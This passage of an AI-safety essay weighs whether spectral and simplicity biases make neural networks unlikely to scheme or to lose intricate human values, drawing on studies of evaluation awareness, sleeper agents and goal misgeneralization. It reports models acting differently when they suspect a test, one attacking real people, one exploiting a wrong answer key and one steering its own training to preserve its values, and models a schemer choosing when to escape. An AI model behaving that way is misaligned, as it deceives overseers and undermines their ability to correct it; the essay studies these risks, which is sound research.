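2. Scheming is a high-frequency behaviour.
3. What holds for frequency over raw inputs also holds for situations as a model represents them.
4. The bias outweighs whatever favours scheming.

### The bias, and a choice that the data leave open

Spectral bias is well established, and transformers have a similar bias toward low sensitivity. But it is a soft bias and has a lasting effect mainly when several functions fit the data equally well.

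Scheming may be just such a case. A successful schemer gives the same answers in training as an honest system, so no training example favours one over the other. As a simple model, put situations on a line that runs from those most like training to those where an escape would succeed, and let the output be 0 for cooperating and 1 for not cooperating. If the kernel's eigenvalues are 1/k², a very wide network prefers the function with the smallest total squared slope. Rising from 0 to 1 over a distance w takes a slope of 1/w, which gives a total of

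w · (1/w)² = 1/w.

An abrupt switch with w = 0.01 therefore costs 100, a gradual one with w = 1 costs 1, and cooperating everywhere costs nothing.

This supports Belrose and Pope's conclusion, because a network that had cooperated on every training example would go on cooperating. But the abruptness of the change matters less than their wording suggests, since even a gradual change is less favoured than no change. Abruptness matters only if something else favours the change, and the outcome then depends on the strength of that influence and the size of w.

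### One rule that produces two behaviours

A schemer's behaviour changes abruptly, but the rule behind it may stay the same. A schemer following the rule "Do what serves my goal" cooperates when resistance would fail and resists when resistance would succeed.

Suppose a system estimates the probability p that an escape would succeed. Cooperating is worth 1 to it, a successful escape 10 and a failed one −10. Trying to escape is then worth

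10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is a straight line in p. At p = 0.54 the attempt is worth 0.8, so the system cooperates. At p = 0.56 it is worth 1.2, so the system tries to escape. The score has risen by only 0.4, but the action has reversed, because picking the higher of two scores turns a gradual change into an abrupt one. A network that only has to produce the scores doesn't need any high frequencies for this.

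That reply is incomplete. Spectral bias concerns the function a network computes, which can be hard to learn even if it is short to write down, as sin(50x) is. The system still has to work out p from what it observes, and one line in a log file might raise p from 0.1 to 0.9. Calling the rule constant answers the argument only if the system estimates p through steps that are each easy to learn, or that it has learned for other reasons. Chess players do this when they look ahead, which lets them find moves that would be very hard to learn as a direct function of the board.

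Belrose and Pope doubt that trained systems work this way. In their view, which they call goal reductionism, a system learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people describe the pattern as a goal. They argue that a separate goal, with a general-purpose mechanism for achieving it, would be inefficient because a network would have to keep information that is useless for its present task. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve.

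They argue that an explicit internal objective would not be enough to produce scheming either. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Generating more plans would lead the system to find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

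The hospital example is a good warning against reading too much into the word "objective". It is a weaker guide to systems that developers train to carry out long tasks by trying things and checking the results, since such training rewards planning that works. The point about shallow networks is also weaker now, because a model that writes out its reasoning can split a long chain of reasoning into many simple steps, just as a transformer can compute parity by writing down the running total.

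Whether scheming is a high-frequency behaviour depends on the kind of system. If a system is a collection of habits, a treacherous turn (the moment when a schemer stops cooperating) would require many of those habits to change together on the same slight cue, and it is hard to see why training would produce that. If a system plans toward a goal, the turn requires little beyond what planning already requires.

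### Cues that are subtle only to people

How abrupt a function is depends on the representation, since that determines which inputs are close together. Two prompts may differ by a few words that a person would skip over, but if the network has an internal feature for "this is a test", it can change its behavior by applying a simple threshold to that feature. The distance w in the earlier model may then be large even though the texts are nearly the same.

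Language models do seem to have something like this feature. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that models develop internal representations that distinguish tests from real use, although nobody explicitly trained them to make the distinction.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the feature in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other mentioned an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity across the pairs to get a single direction, which they used to sort other prompts. At each model's best layer, they could use it to tell a real conversation from an honesty-test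 question more than 70% of the time when given one of each, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the two models whose training stages are public, the separation was already there after pretraining and became clearer with the first round of instruction training. However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show suspicion.

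The models may partly be recognizing exam-style questions rather than tests as such. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On the same measure, the best model scored 71% and people scored 82%, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. The researchers then used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently. The best score fell to 62%, and several models that had looked capable dropped to about chance because they had been sorting by format.

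But linear classifiers that read the models' internal activity still scored above 98% after rewording that had pushed the models' own answers below chance. A model can therefore represent the distinction internally without using it well in its answers.

Recent large models also openly raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. This makes it hard to argue that the difference between a test and real use is too subtle for such a model to take into account.

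The figure comes only from tests, so a model that considered the possibility of a test in every conversation would score just as high without being able to tell tests from real use. A schemer must distinguish the two correctly nearly every time, because one mistake could expose it. A signal that ranks three pairs in ten wrongly would therefore be of little use to it.

A scheming model also has to judge whether an escape would succeed, not just whether the situation is real, so the evidence on evaluation awareness covers only part of the cue that Belrose and Pope described. But their argument relied on the cue being subtle, and how subtle a cue looks to a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for a model to represent.

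### Noticing a test is not scheming

A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behavior. If its behavior does change, the reason may be unrelated to any hidden goal, as when a person drives more carefully during a driving test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from what it calls evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not one expects to be observed. Anthropic asks its models for invariance but permits awareness.

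By Anthropic's measure, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company says little about how much the behaviour changed or whether it changed for the better.

Nayan and colleagues measured changes in behaviour directly, by adding different framings to the same harmful requests. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance rate by 30 percentage points. Telling models that the situation was real lowered average compliance by 5.8 points, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it by 4.8. A schemer would respond to these last two statements in opposite ways, but these models responded to both in nearly the same way, which looks more like general caution. Most framings had no clear effect on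 most models, and only 21 of the 140 comparisons were statistically significant.

In another case, during a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is alarming, but it is close to the reverse of scheming, since a schemer would behave well when it suspected a test.

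The pattern closest to scheming comes from a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. When peralice added an opening sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the share only from 57% to 53%.

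One sentence changed the model's behaviour a lot, and the model behaved better when told of the test, as a schemer would. The change seems to be a by-product of training, which makes it more relevant to spontaneous scheming than a deliberately trained trigger would be. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this sentence because it had looked the most telling in earlier tests. The cue was also completely explicit, and cheating on a task doesn't require a long-term goal. The result is evidence against the idea that training won't make behaviour depend sharply on a small cue, but it doesn't show that such a cue would trigger a treacherous turn.

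### What a deliberately trained switch shows

Researchers have also built conditional behaviour into models on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave badly only when a prompt contained a particular cue. Standard safety training largely removed this hidden behaviour from small models, but the behaviour survived in large ones.

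This shows that ordinary transformers can represent a switch of this kind, that gradient descent can find it, and that further training on other examples does not necessarily smooth it away. The low-frequency argument is therefore wrong if it is taken to mean that networks *cannot* learn such a switch. Belrose and Pope claimed only that training is unlikely to produce one by default, and the relevance of *Sleeper Agents* to that claim was disputed in the comments below their essay.

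The dispute began over how to formalise the counting argument. Hubinger argued that it should be stated in terms of computer programs, with shorter programs counting for more, and that a count done this way does not predict that networks overfit. Nora Belrose replied that weighting programs by length already assumes a lot about what is likely, and that deep learning does not meaningfully resemble this idealised kind of inference. Hubinger answered that he was very sceptical of informal arguments about simplicity. He said he had many ways of adjusting the mathematics to fit real networks better, and that most of them left the conclusion unchanged.

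Belrose thought an obviously incorrect formalism was much worse than none. She added that her own case was not informal, since the literature on spectral bias is rigorous and based on facts about how networks behave. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, sided with her against Hubinger. He thought most of Hubinger's reasoning about simplicity was also informal, or formal only in name, and that the symbols made it harder to criticise. He also objected to the demand for a rival model, because a person can point out a flaw in an argument without having a better one.

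Hubinger then compared his formalism to a proof checker, which catches errors in reasoning but doesn't check whether the assumptions are true. This modest claim is probably fair, but Turner worried that readers would read more into it and make major life decisions based on arguments that looked more solid than they were.

Both sides agreed that experiments would be better than theory, but they disagreed about what *Sleeper Agents* had shown. Hubinger said it disproved the hypothesis that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, at least in large models. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. He said they had shown that training a model on other things doesn't make it forget a trained response, but had not studied deceptive reasoning that a model arrives at by itself because it serves some other goal. Training might affect the two quite differently.

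Turner illustrated this by imagining the opposite result. Suppose researchers had trained models to reason in an aligned way in one context, then trained them to be mean in others, and the aligned reasoning had survived. Nobody would say this proved that training can't remove aligned reasoning.

Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but maintained that the results were by far the strongest evidence available. He pointed out that some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning was deceptive during safety training, even while the models gave good answers, and safety training did not make it less deceptive. When the training included inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, the reasoning became more deceptive. Turner thought other evidence outweighed this, such as how well models trained to follow instructions generalise.

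Turner was right about the main point. In *Sleeper Agents*, the training data contained many examples both with and without the cue, so the data determined the switch. A spontaneous schemer would have to acquire its switch without such examples. Belrose and Pope's essay describes a similar case, in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and their parameters were often close to those of normal networks. Ordinary training nevertheless doesn't produce them. The fact that researchers can deliberately train a network to do something is therefore weak evidence about how often it happens otherwise.

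Hubinger's results suggest, however, that if a switch arose in a large model, neither spectral bias nor standard safety training would reliably remove it.

### "High-frequency" as a description of behaviour

Belrose's appeal to the rigour of the literature is only partly convincing. The theorems concern waves on a circle, harmonics on a sphere and products of bits. They support the claim that the bias exists, but none of them covers a behaviour like "escapes when it can". Other readers have objected that the step from frequency to deception is too vague to assess, because nobody has shown how to build high-level behaviour out of low-frequency parts and check whether the result is still low-frequency. One of them added that the opposing claim, that maximising a goal has a short description, is about as vague.

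Quintin Pope himself had noted this difficulty in an earlier review of research on inductive bias. He wrote that the neural tangent kernel makes it easy to rank functions by frequency but very hard to say anything about values or deception. He thought the best hope was to study the kernels of pretrained language models, because pretraining has probably reshaped them to make meaningful behaviours easier to learn. If pretraining does this, frequency over the raw text is the wrong thing to measure.

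Whether scheming is too abrupt to be learned can depend on the measure of abruptness. A treacherous turn would be a rare exception, like the file program's refusals. A rule with such an exception has very low average sensitivity, because its output is nearly always the same, but the exception is a narrow spike that a network would be slow to learn. Belrose and Pope presumably meant something closer to the spike, but they didn't define it, and the evidence that transformers favour low average sensitivity doesn't support their argument.

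Researchers could test the claim by adapting the method that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used on blended photographs. They would change a scenario step by step from an obvious test to an obvious opportunity to scheme, and record how the model's choices change. The experiment by peralice is a crude version of this with a single step.

### Ordinary competence also needs sharp changes

The low-frequency argument may rule out abilities that current models already have. The file rule, a "not" in a sentence and the position of one pawn in a chess endgame all require a small cue to change the output sharply, and current models handle a great many distinctions of this kind. They would not be useful if spectral bias kept networks from reacting sharply to small cues.

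Belrose and Pope use the same form of objection against the counting argument. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems out of 100 million. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers get most of the other problems wrong, so by counting alone we should expect the network to fail on new problems, but it doesn't. They conclude that an argument that implies something false about ordinary networks should not be trusted about schemers, a standard that also casts some doubt on their own argument.

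Defenders of the argument have a good reply, which is that training corrects incompetence. A model that ignores "not" makes errors that raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects them until the model gets the distinction right. Nothing comparable pushes a model toward a treacherous turn, because a turn that never happens in training can't lower the loss. Spectral bias could therefore be overcome where fitting the data requires a fine distinction, and still determine what the model learns where it doesn't.

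How well this defends the argument depends on how many of the abilities needed for scheming a model learns in ordinary training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in a later comment on the essay, in reply to the claim that deception is more complicated than honesty because it involves long-term planning. He accepted that randomly initialised networks can't deceive anyone effectively, and that even GPT-5 had some limits in this respect. But people who worry about scheming are asking about powerful future systems, and assuming such a system exists means assuming that training has already overcome the bias against these abilities.

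Suppose one training run in ten produces a system that could deceive its developers for a long time, and one in five of those systems schemes. Scheming then occurs in 2% of all runs, but in 20% of the runs that people worry about. A bias that made systems capable of such deception rarer would lower the 2% figure without changing the 20% figure.

Byrnes's point answers the low-frequency argument about ability, but not about inclination. A system that can run a company's computer network must already be able to tell a test environment from a live one, and to judge which of its plans would work. But knowing when it could get away with something doesn't make a system disposed to do it, and a bias toward smooth functions might still favour systems that behave the same way in test and live environments. Byrnes also granted that deception takes more computation than honesty, since the system has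 to keep track of both the truth and its story, though he thought the difference might be negligible.

Byrnes thinks the counting argument survives in another form, which could favour scheming enough to outweigh the bias. A specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that names helpfulness, so a bias toward short descriptions could favour an arbitrary goal. A system with an arbitrary goal could still do well in training, because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to answer correctly while it is under observation.

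Another reader of the essay thought experience with simple systems was more encouraging. Langosco and colleagues had trained a system to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand edge, so the system learned to go right. Putting the coin elsewhere in just a few percent of games fixed this. Byrnes replied that the game-playing system was far too simple to scheme. Moving the coin worked because getting the coin and going right then required different actions. No change to the training tasks would have that effect on a capable schemer, unless it mistook a test for a real opportunity.

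Training may also reward attention to oversight more directly, which would weaken the claim that nothing in the data pushes toward a switch. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task in which Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway. The model correctly reasoned that an honest answer would score worse. In a task like this, the distinction between what is true and what the grader will accept affects the reward, so training gives the model an incentive to learn it.

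The same post lists "sparks of scheming" in several recent models, including attempts by Fable 5.2 to steer its own training to preserve its values. N8 Programs doesn't count these as scheming, because they are not coherent or insidious enough and the models give mostly benevolent motives. But some ingredients of scheming have appeared in models that nobody set out to make deceptive. Someone who had put the chance of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% should probably raise it.

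Lowering someone's probability of scheming from 10% to 0.1% requires evidence that is about 111 times as likely if training doesn't produce schemers as if it does, which is a lot to expect from arguments like this one. Belrose and Pope rely on several considerations, and their criticism of counting arguments doesn't depend on spectral bias. The low-frequency argument can supply only a small part of that factor as long as nobody can say how abrupt a treacherous turn is in a model's own representation.

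## The argument that intricate values would be smoothed away

A bias toward smooth functions could also work against good behaviour. Most people think it is fine to give a colleague's home address to someone who wants to send flowers, but not if the two have just gone through a violent break-up. The request may look almost the same in both cases, and a network that learned only the general rule would still handle nearly all such requests well.

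The argument that AI systems would lose distinctions like this has three premises:

1. Human values contain thresholds and narrow exceptions.
2. Networks learn a smoother or simpler approximation instead.
3. A system that optimises the approximation strongly enough brings about outcomes that people would reject.

Different authors hold them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, defended versions of the first and third in essays that predate modern deep learning. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defends the first two, but appeals to a general simplicity bias and does not mention spectral bias. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiments by Rahaman and colleagues, but to support the opposite hope, that the bias will remove mistakes from human feedback.

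### Complicated values and abrupt ones

Yudkowsky writes in *In Praise of Boredom* that people don't notice "all the tiny tweaks that fine-tune our moral categories". In *Value is Fragile*, from 2009, he argues that losing a single value could make the future worthless. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Another mind might seek the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anybody. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

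The Alignment Forum entry *complexity of value* separates two claims. Values are complex if no short set of rules captures them, and fragile if losing a small part of the rules leads to results that most people would find unacceptable. Similarly, dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to that friend.

Neither claim implies that values change abruptly. Suppose the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of 1,000 features, with unrelated weights. This function is long to write down, but it is linear, so it has almost no high-frequency content and spectral bias is not a problem for it. The rule "Nothing above 0.99 is acceptable" is short, but spectral bias is a problem for it because acceptability changes abruptly at 0.99.

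Yudkowsky's examples also involve losing whole considerations rather than blurring boundaries. Suppose a future is worth P·V, where P is how pleasant it is and V is how varied, each between 0 and 1. This function is smooth, so spectral bias gives no reason to expect a network to lose V. If P and V varied independently and uniformly in the training data, the best prediction that ignored V would leave more than half of the variance in value unexplained, and training would correct the omission. The network could miss V if every training example had plenty of variety, but that would be a flaw in the data.

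### When training prefers a simpler solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue more directly that training could lose the details. They imagine developers specifying good behaviour in a constitution and thousands of pages of rules. Even if only one way of behaving fits the whole specification perfectly, a shortcut that complies on most inputs may be much simpler, and training may find that instead.

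They base this on singular learning theory, which studies an idealised learner that assigns probabilities to regions of parameter settings and updates them as data arrive. After n examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

n·ℓ + λ·log n,

where ℓ is the solution's average loss per example and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. A solution has a low λ if many nearby parameter settings do almost as well.

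Suppose the accurate solution's loss is 0.01 lower than the shortcut's, but its λ is 100 higher. The learner favors the shortcut until n/log n reaches 10,000, at about 117,000 examples. As in the description-length account of the file rule, the learner always favors the accurate solution given enough data, but it needs more data when the exceptions are rarer.

This simplicity bias differs from spectral bias because the coefficient λ depends on how precisely the parameters must be set, not on how fast the output varies. The two biases may often favour the same solutions, since abrupt functions tend to need finely tuned parameters, but the theory doesn't imply that a smooth solution always has the lower λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes the idealised learner, not gradient descent.

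Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They checked its predictions on a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. In one set of runs, the cheese was in a random square in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. The estimated λ averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these stages, and the shortfall from the best possible score dropped sharply at each change. A developer who stopped training in the second stage would have had a mouse that sought the corner.

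In these runs the simplification was only temporary. But when the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse keeps seeking the corner even after the cheese is moved. Elliott and colleagues add that a simple policy could be dangerous as well as crude. For instance, a general habit of acquiring resources across many tasks might be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each task.

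### What a maximiser does with a small error

The third premise is about a system that searches for the option that scores highest under its learned values. Suppose each option is a number x between 0 and 1. The true value of an option is x if x is at most 0.99 and −10 otherwise. The system has learned to value every option at x.

A random choice lands above 0.99 only 1% of the time, and the learned value is then too high by about 11, so the average error is about 0.11. A system that picks the option with the highest learned value chooses x = 1 every time. It gets −10 when it could have had 0.99, so optimisation turns the same error into a loss of about 11, a hundred times the average for a random choice.

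*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies the general form of this problem. It shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy that falls far short of the best one, mainly because optimising the policy changes which situations come up. It also proves that a low enough error rules this out. Suppose there are 100 options, all equally common in the data. If the average error is 0.001, no option can be off by more than 0.1, so a maximiser loses at most 0.2. With a million options and the same average error, one option could be off by 1,000.

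But a network trained on the true values would be unlikely to learn x everywhere. If its examples cover the range evenly, ignoring the exception adds about 1.2 to the average squared error, while the variance of x itself is only 0.08. The exception therefore affects the loss far more than everything else the network has to learn, and training would push the network strongly toward fitting it.

Smoothing a severe exception can even make a maximiser cautious. Suppose the network learns, for each option, the average value of all the options within 0.05 of it. The −10s then lower the learned value of every option above 0.94, so the maximiser chooses 0.94 and loses only 0.05. The table compares this with two other cases, one in which raters gave the options above 0.99 a score of 0.9, and one in which the data contained no options above 0.99.

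| Rating above 0.99 | Choice if the network fits the data exactly | Choice if the network smooths the data |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.99, loses nothing | 0.94, loses 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.99, loses nothing | 1, loses 11 |
| No examples | 1, loses 11 | 1, loses 11 |

Smoothing causes the disaster only in the middle row. There, the raters noticed a problem but treated it as minor, so ignoring the exception adds just 0.00009 to the squared error. This can easily happen in practice, since reward models have given almost the same score to a correct answer and to one with a subtle mistake. In the last row, the network has nothing to smooth because the sample doesn't include the exception, which a hundred random examples would miss 37% of the time.

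The argument is therefore weakest for exceptions that people know and feel strongly about, such as rules against killing. It is stronger for exceptions that rarely come up in training, or that look unimportant until a system optimises hard enough to reach them.

### Typical faces and the most face-like image

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that leaving out boredom is the wrong kind of mistake to worry about. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, but networks that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, which shrink with more data.

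Grace adds that small errors may be tolerable. People's values differ, partly because people also learn them from examples, and most people don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values it was meant to learn, because its real values could be almost anything.

The reply works well against the fear of a missing component, but it is weaker evidence about spectral bias, which Grace doesn't discuss. Eyelashes and pores have a high image frequency, but a generator can draw them while its output changes only gradually with its input. An exception in human values needs a high function frequency, meaning that the output must change sharply when the input changes slightly.

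Some critics instead argued that a generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for an extreme. They expected the image that a face detector rates highest to look nothing like a person. Others replied that agents don't choose this way. Somebody looking for a friend, for example, doesn't search for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of friendliness. The disagreement is about how hard future systems will search, and over how many options. If a flaw affects one plan in a million, a system that picks the best of ten ordinary plans is unlikely to find it, but a system that compares a billion plans probably will.

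Faces are also easier to judge than the results of a plan. Nearly everybody can tell at a glance when a face is wrong, so the training data for faces are reliable. But people can approve a plan whose results would horrify them, and a network that learned their judgements perfectly would reproduce that error.

### How well language models draw moral distinctions

Language models offer more direct evidence than faces. They can discuss exceptions to moral rules at length, but standard tests may overstate their ability to spot those exceptions. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that such tests usually highlight the morally relevant facts in advance. It instead tests models on scenarios that hide those facts among irrelevant details, and compares the models' answers with those of ordinary people and professional philosophers.

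*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models by altering scenarios in ways that left the moral facts unchanged. The models identified substantially the same morally relevant features before and after the alterations, although they listed a different number of them. This counts against the idea that networks cannot represent fine moral detail in text.

A model that learns such detail may still not act on it consistently. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated dilemmas. It measured whether a model's verdicts stayed the same when only the punctuation, wording or tool names changed, and whether they moved steadily in one direction as the harm increased. It concludes that such agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment.

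But failures on these tests would not support the smoothing argument. A model that changes its verdict because a tool is renamed is too sensitive to an irrelevant detail. A model whose verdicts switch back and forth as the harm grows has learned a function with more high-frequency content than the correct one. Reward models have a similar weakness, since rewording can change their scores greatly.

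*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that good answers about moral scenarios do not show that a model has any concern for what it describes. A model could therefore explain an exception perfectly when asked and still act on an objective that leaves it out. The tests of moral sensitivity make it hard to argue that networks can't learn the distinctions, but they give little evidence about which distinctions guide a system's behavior.

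### Smoothing away mistakes

Harris and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that a simplicity bias might lead the network to the behaviour people intended despite the errors in human feedback, if good behaviour is simpler than good behaviour plus those errors. They point to earlier experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its mistakes.

A network cannot distinguish an isolated exception in its data that reflects a moral insight from one that is a mistake. If the true value in the example above were x everywhere, and careless raters had produced the −10s, smoothing them away would be right. Any bias strong enough to remove rare mistakes will also tend to remove rare but correct exceptions, unless something else in the data or in pretraining supports them.

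The bias also doesn't help with mistakes that follow a simple pattern. "Agree with the user" is a simple rule, so a preference for simple rules could not remove it. Harris and colleagues trained a model to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct, but also rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. After ordinary training, it accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time, about as often as before. They also trained models with prompts that stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, then tested them with prompts describing an evaluator who couldn't be swayed. The rate fell to 21.6% on average, although three of the nine runs failed to improve.

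### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of a simpler goal replacing the intended one is CoinRun, the coin-collecting game that came up in the debate about scheming. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully past the obstacles to the end of the level.

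An agent that ignores the coin still hits it fairly often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so most of the trained agent's successes were probably accidental.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

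Underdetermination explains the original failure, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Smoothness may help explain which one the agent learned, since always going right doesn't depend on the coin's position. But going toward the coin is also a simple policy. It requires one change of direction when the coin is behind the agent, a situation that never arose in training.

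Other results from the same paper are harder to explain by smoothness. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, though frequency gives no obvious reason to favour colour over shape. In another maze, where only opening chests earned a reward, an agent trained with too few keys to open them all kept collecting keys it no longer needed. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because finding keys happens more often than opening chests.

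Even within one agent, the value function and the policy can learn different goals. In CoinRun, the value function gave its highest scores beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The policy had learned something else. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A learned to choose by position.

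Agents can learn the wrong goal even when the training data slightly favour the intended one, so underdetermination does not explain every failure. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from a simpler one. In two of their three maze games, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%, and in the third until it reached about 1%. Much longer training helped a little in the third game, so the failure there was partly a delay in learning the intended goal.

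These experiments support a limited form of the second premise. Training can produce a simpler goal than the intended one when evidence against the simpler goal is rare, and the remedy was always more of that evidence. But the intended goals were themselves simple, so the experiments don't show that networks smooth away intricate ones.

For human values, the difficulty is knowing which examples to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the choice by training agents more often on levels where they seem to fall furthest short of the best possible score. In the game with cheese in a corner, agents learned the intended goal under every version they tested when only 1% of the original levels distinguished it from the wrong one. The method depends on the reward being reliable in those unusual levels.

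On the line from 0 to 1, a maximiser would find the exception with its first choice. If that choice is made in a simulation and people score the result at −10, the next round of training will include the missing example. The search doesn't help if they score it at 0.9, or if the first choice is made in the real world and nobody can undo it.
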